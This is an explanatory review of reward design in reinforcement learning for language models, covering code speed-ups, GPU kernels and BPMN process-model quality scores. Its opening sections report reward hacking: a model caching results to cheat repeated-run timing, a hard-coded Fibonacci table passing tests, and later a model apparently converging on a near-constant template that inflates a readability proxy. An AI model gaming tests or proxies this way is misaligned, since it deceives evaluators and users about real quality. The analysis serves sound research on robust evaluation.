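Feng and colleagues' evaluation ran each program several times on the same input and averaged the run times to reduce noise, which gave their model a way to cheat. The model added a cache, which stores the answer from the first run and returns it in later ones. A function that needs one second would then average a tenth of a second over ten runs, or almost nothing if an untimed warm-up run came first, but a user who called it once would still wait the full second.

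Feng and colleagues trace this to the lack of isolation between runs. Starting each repetition in a new process would empty the cache, and changing the input each time would make the cache useless. ACECode also averages repeated runs, so it needs the same precaution.

In a second case, the task was to compute Fibonacci numbers, and the model wrote out a table of the first 31 answers. This passed every test and was very fast, but it failed on larger inputs. If the problem allows only inputs up to 30, the table is a good solution and not cheating. Otherwise it is a false pass, which tests with larger inputs would catch.

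A program can also become less useful even when its speedup is real. Chambon and colleagues' models learned to leave out class wrappers and other interface code, because these take a little time and the training tests didn't need them. Software that expects the interface can't use such a program. For models intended for general use, Chambon and colleagues suggest adding constraints that preserve the interface.

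### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Libraries already have correct kernels for common operations, so a new one is often worth writing only if it is faster. The natural reward is the *speed-up*, the old running time divided by the new one. Jing and colleagues cite CUDA-L1 (2025) as a system that trains language models to write kernels with this reward. They argue that raw speed-ups work for such specialised tasks, but not for a mixture of tasks where some can be sped up far more than others. Their own results are weak evidence about kernels, because only 16 of their 306 test tasks use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.

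A GPU kernel is easy to mistime because the CPU launches it and continues without waiting for the result. If the timer stops at that point, it records only the launch, and a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds may appear to take 0.02, a hundredfold speed-up. The test program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer, and then check the output.

A single error of this kind can distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose six of eight correct kernels are no faster than the original, one is really twice as fast, and a timing error makes the last appear 100 times as fast. The mean speed-up is 13.5, so GRPO gives the kernel that is twice as fast an advantage of −0.35 and the mistimed one +2.65. Using the logarithm of the speed-up as the reward raises the advantage of the kernel that is twice as fast to +0.02, but the mistimed one still gets +2.62.

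## Rewards for the quality of process models

A timer can rank two correct programs, but some formal outputs are mainly for people to read, and no program directly measures which of two correct versions is better. One example is the *process model*, a formal description of how steps of work follow one another. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to write process models from text, using six versions of a reward with three measures of quality.

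### Two diagrams of one process

The models use BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard diagram language. Circles mark the start and end, rectangles are tasks, arrows show their order, and diamonds, called *gateways*, split the path into branches or rejoin them. An exclusive gateway sends the process down one branch, and a parallel gateway sends it down all of them at once.

Suppose an order arrives and a clerk checks the stock. The company ships the goods from its warehouse or orders them from a supplier, then sends an invoice. A clear model of this process has four tasks, a start, an end, and one pair of exclusive gateways around the choice.

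A tangled model can allow the same sequences of work. Its supplier branch contains a second choice, between two copies of the task "Order from supplier". It also puts the invoice between two parallel gateways whose second branch is empty. Both models are valid, but the tangled one has six gateways, although two would be enough.

### Three scores, and no judge

The scores come from a framework by Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, a group that includes all three authors of the training study. A program first checks that the output is a readable BPMN file with at least two elements. It then computes three scores between 0 and 1:

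- *syntactic quality* is the average of 16 rules, for example that every task has a label and every split has a matching join;
- *pragmatic quality*, meaning how easily a person can understand the model, is the average of 15 measures of size and structure, each converted to a score by fixed thresholds;
- *semantic quality*, meaning whether the model describes the right process, is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference model.

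The first two scores need only the process model, while the third also needs a reference. None uses a judge. By contrast, *Specializing large language models for process modeling via reinforcement learning* (Berti et al., 2025) combined structural and behavioural checks with a language model's assessment.

Both order models follow every syntactic rule that applies to them. The table shows five of the pragmatic measures, with raw values in brackets. The last column is for a third model, which leaves out the supplier and always ships from the warehouse.

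| Measure | Clear | Tangled | No supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways | 0.75 (2) | 0.25 (6) | 1 (0) |
| Elements on the longest path | 1 (7) | 0.75 (11) | 1 (5) |
| Deepest nesting | 0.75 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 1 (0) |
| Extra parallel paths | 1 (0) | 0.25 (1) | 1 (0) |
| Density (share of possible arrows used) | 0.75 (0.14) | 1 (0.10) | 0.75 (0.20) |
| Sum | 4.25 | 2.75 | 4.75 |

These measures give the tangled model a pragmatic score 1.5/15, or 0.10, lower than the clear model's. Density changes in the wrong direction, because adding elements makes a diagram sparser. The model that omits the supplier gets the highest sum, although it is wrong whenever the warehouse is empty, and only the semantic score can detect the omission.

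One of the semantic score's measures compares labels letter by letter, so "Send bill" gets only 0.5 against the reference label "Send invoice". Another measure allows for synonyms, but Lauer and colleagues acknowledge that the score can still penalise valid wording or a different level of detail.

### Six versions of the reward

A valid output earns a weighted sum of its three scores,

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3,$$

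where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are its syntactic, pragmatic and semantic quality, and the weights add up to 1. Every invalid output gets the same fixed reward $p$, so there is no partial credit of the kind tried in optimisation modelling. The six versions differ in the weights and the penalty:

| Reward | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, first run | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
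| Equal, second run | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| No penalty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Syntax-weighted | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | −1 |
| Clarity-weighted | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | −1 |
| Content-weighted | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | −1 |

The first two are mathematically identical. Rombach and colleagues programmed them separately, to see whether the implementation made a difference.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,552 process descriptions in German and English, some of them synthetic. For each reward, they trained one copy that had first learned to imitate the reference models and one that had not. They used GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) with four samples per group. GSPO computes advantages as GRPO does but clips the probability ratio of the whole output instead of each token's.

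### What training changed

The tests used 105 other descriptions with one output for each. The quality scores are averages over valid outputs only. These are the results for the models that had first learned by imitation:

| Reward | Llama: syntactic | Llama: pragmatic | Llama: semantic | Llama: valid | Qwen: syntactic | Qwen: pragmatic | Qwen: semantic | Qwen: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
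| Imitation only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Equal, first run | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Equal, second run | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| No penalty | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Syntax-weighted | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Clarity-weighted | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
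| Content-weighted | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

The largest effect of equal weights was on validity, especially for Llama, whose valid outputs rose from 36 to over 100. The pragmatic score rose by more than 0.11 for both models. The semantic score rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen, but the fall was not statistically significant.

Tripling the weight of one score relative to the others mostly failed to raise it. Llama's syntactic score was lowest under the syntax-weighted reward, and its pragmatic score was the lowest of the trained versions under the clarity-weighted reward. The clarity-weighted reward raised Qwen's pragmatic score but lowered its syntactic score. The content-weighted reward raised Qwen's pragmatic score even more, but lowered its semantic score, which it was supposed to favour. Every version gave each score some weight, so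 the experiment can't show what happens to a quality that isn't rewarded.

The published figures make it possible to check whether the weighted rewards brought an improvement that the separate averages don't show. The table compares the average reward each model earns on the test descriptions under its own training reward with what the first equal-weight model would earn under the same reward.

| Training reward | Llama: trained on it | Llama: equal weights | Qwen: trained on it | Qwen: equal weights |
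|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-weighted | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Clarity-weighted | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Content-weighted | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

In five of the six cases, the equal-weight model scores higher on the weighted reward than the model trained on that reward. Those five weighted runs failed to maximise their reward, rather than trading one quality for another, partly because they produced more invalid outputs.

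### Identical rewards, different results

Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights are the most robust choice. The two equal-weight runs show how uncertain this is. For Llama after imitation, they differ by 0.057 in syntactic quality. Without imitation, the difference is much larger:

| Reward, no imitation first | Llama: syntactic | Llama: pragmatic | Llama: semantic | Llama: valid | Qwen: syntactic | Qwen: pragmatic | Qwen: semantic | Qwen: valid |
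|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, first run | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Equal, second run | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.577 | 39 | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.609 | 87 |
| No penalty | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.583 | 76 | 0.784 | 0.935 | 0.598 | 97 |
| Syntax-weighted | 0.769 | 0.843 | 0.540 | 26 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.586 | 90 |
| Clarity-weighted | 0.836 | 0.929 | 0.517 | 83 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.584 | 88 |
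| Content-weighted | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.588 | 93 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.594 | 96 |

Of the two Llama runs with equal weights, one ended with a syntactic quality of 0.664 and 88 valid outputs, and the other with 0.839 and 39. The gap might come from chance or from an unnoticed difference between the two programs, but it can't come from the reward formula.

The low score of 0.664 nearly matches Llama's 0.662 after imitation with the syntax-weighted reward. Rombach and colleagues attribute the syntax-weighted collapse to the weights, but a single run can't establish that cause, because a similar collapse happened in only one of two matching equal-weight runs. Without imitation, the content-weighted reward also gave Llama better syntactic and semantic scores and more valid outputs than either equal-weight run.

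The same caution applies to the finding that Llama needs imitation first. Imitation raised syntactic quality by 0.262 in the first equal-weight run but by only 0.030 in the second, though it increased the number of valid outputs in both.

Significance tests don't solve this problem, because they can show that two trained models differ on these descriptions but not that a new run with the same reward would differ in the same way. Even the difference between the two equal-weight Llama runs after imitation is highly significant (adjusted p < 0.00002). The gain in pragmatic quality is better supported, because it appears in both equal-weight runs of both models.

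### A penalty that seemed to preserve variety

Removing the penalty hardly affected Llama after imitation, but Qwen's syntactic scores clustered around 0.750 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues infer that Qwen wrote nearly the same simple structure for every description. They suggest that the penalty normally prevents this because different processes need different structures to be valid.

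But the validity check doesn't use the description, and Qwen produced 104 valid outputs without the penalty, more than with it. One template can evidently pass the check for almost every process. The paper also says the penalty made no difference for Llama because Llama already wrote valid models reliably after imitation, but only 36 of its 105 outputs were valid at that point.

The penalty may instead work by weakening the pressure on quality. Suppose three valid samples earn 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and a fourth is invalid. With a penalty of −1, the best and worst valid samples get advantages of +0.64 and +0.51. With no penalty, they get +0.72 and +0.43, so the gap between them more than doubles. A policy trained without the penalty would move faster towards whatever raises the scores most easily. Nobody has tested this account, but Qwen's syntactic score also fell without the penalty when no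 imitation came first.

The template didn't even maximize its own reward. If invalid outputs count as 0, it averages 0.75 on the test descriptions, while the first equal-weight model would average 0.76. Imitation alone would average 0.56, and the increase from there to 0.75 comes entirely from having more valid outputs.

### What a weight does

Training can lower a heavily weighted score if points on another score are easier to gain. Suppose that leaving out part of a process raises the pragmatic score by 0.25 and lowers the semantic score by 0.05. Under the content-weighted reward, the shorter model gains $0.25/5 = 0.05$ for clarity and loses $0.05 \times 3/5 = 0.03$ for content, so its total reward rises even though content has three times the weight of clarity. This would produce the pattern seen in Qwen, where the content-weighted reward raised clarity and lowered content.

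*Decomposer* (2026), a project on turning music into programs, describes the general problem: the parts of a reward that vary most can dominate the advantage whatever their weights. *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each part within the group before adding them up. In a group with two short and two full models that otherwise score the same, the two methods disagree:

| | Short models | Full models |
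|---|---|---|
| Normalise the weighted sum (GRPO, GSPO) | +1 | −1 |
| Normalise each score, then add with weights | +0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | −0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4 |

(GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch, but this doesn't change which models it favours here.) *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that the spread of a sum depends on how its parts vary together. Here clarity and content largely cancel out, leaving a difference of only 0.02, which the rescaling enlarges as it did the 1% difference between fast programs.

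Normalising each score separately doesn't avoid this enlargement, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds harmful when rewards are noisy and close together. It also doesn't stop related scores from counting twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the total.

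That matters for process models because five of the 15 pragmatic measures are measures of size, and a larger model tends to do worse on several of them at once. Even equal weights involve such choices. If each quality gets a third of the reward, each syntactic rule has a weight of 1/48 and each similarity measure 1/21, because there are 16 rules and seven similarity measures.

### Who decides what is clear

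Better normalisation would make training follow the weights more faithfully, but someone still has to choose the weights. In optimisation modelling, a user can time two correct formulations and keep the faster one, but a process diagram offers no similar test of how much clarity would make up for a missing step. An auditor may want every exception in the model, while a new employee may want an overview. Lauer and colleagues found no evidence for weighting any measure above another and chose equal weights as a transparent starting point. They warn against reading the combined score as a general measure of quality.

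The clarity score is also only a proxy for readability, as the size of a formulation was for its solving time in EfficientOpt. Lauer and colleagues asked five experienced consultants to model nine processes. The consultants averaged 0.737 in pragmatic quality, below ten of the eleven language models on the same descriptions, but had the highest semantic score. Either their diagrams were less readable, or they scored lower because they included more of the process. The study did not test the diagrams on readers, so it could not determine which. The score also does not measure loops or layout, though layout affects how easily people can read a diagram.

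Reinforcement learning then raised this score to between 0.92 and 0.96 for most versions of Qwen. The suspected template has the highest pragmatic score in the study, which contradicts Rombach and colleagues' argument that gains in reward are genuine gains in quality because each score reflects properties anyone can inspect. The template's semantic score is only 0.02 below that of the first equal-weight run, so the loss barely shows in the comparison with a reference.

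They also count as a benefit that Llama's pragmatic scores became less than a sixth as variable after training with equal weights. But complicated processes need larger diagrams, which should score lower. Nearly constant scores across 105 different processes could mean that Llama writes consistently clear diagrams or that it leaves out parts of the complicated processes. To find out, someone would have to give people the diagrams and ask them questions about the processes, including the exceptions. The answers could also show which of the 15 measures predict understanding, though not how much completeness a particular user would give up for a diagram that is easier to understand.
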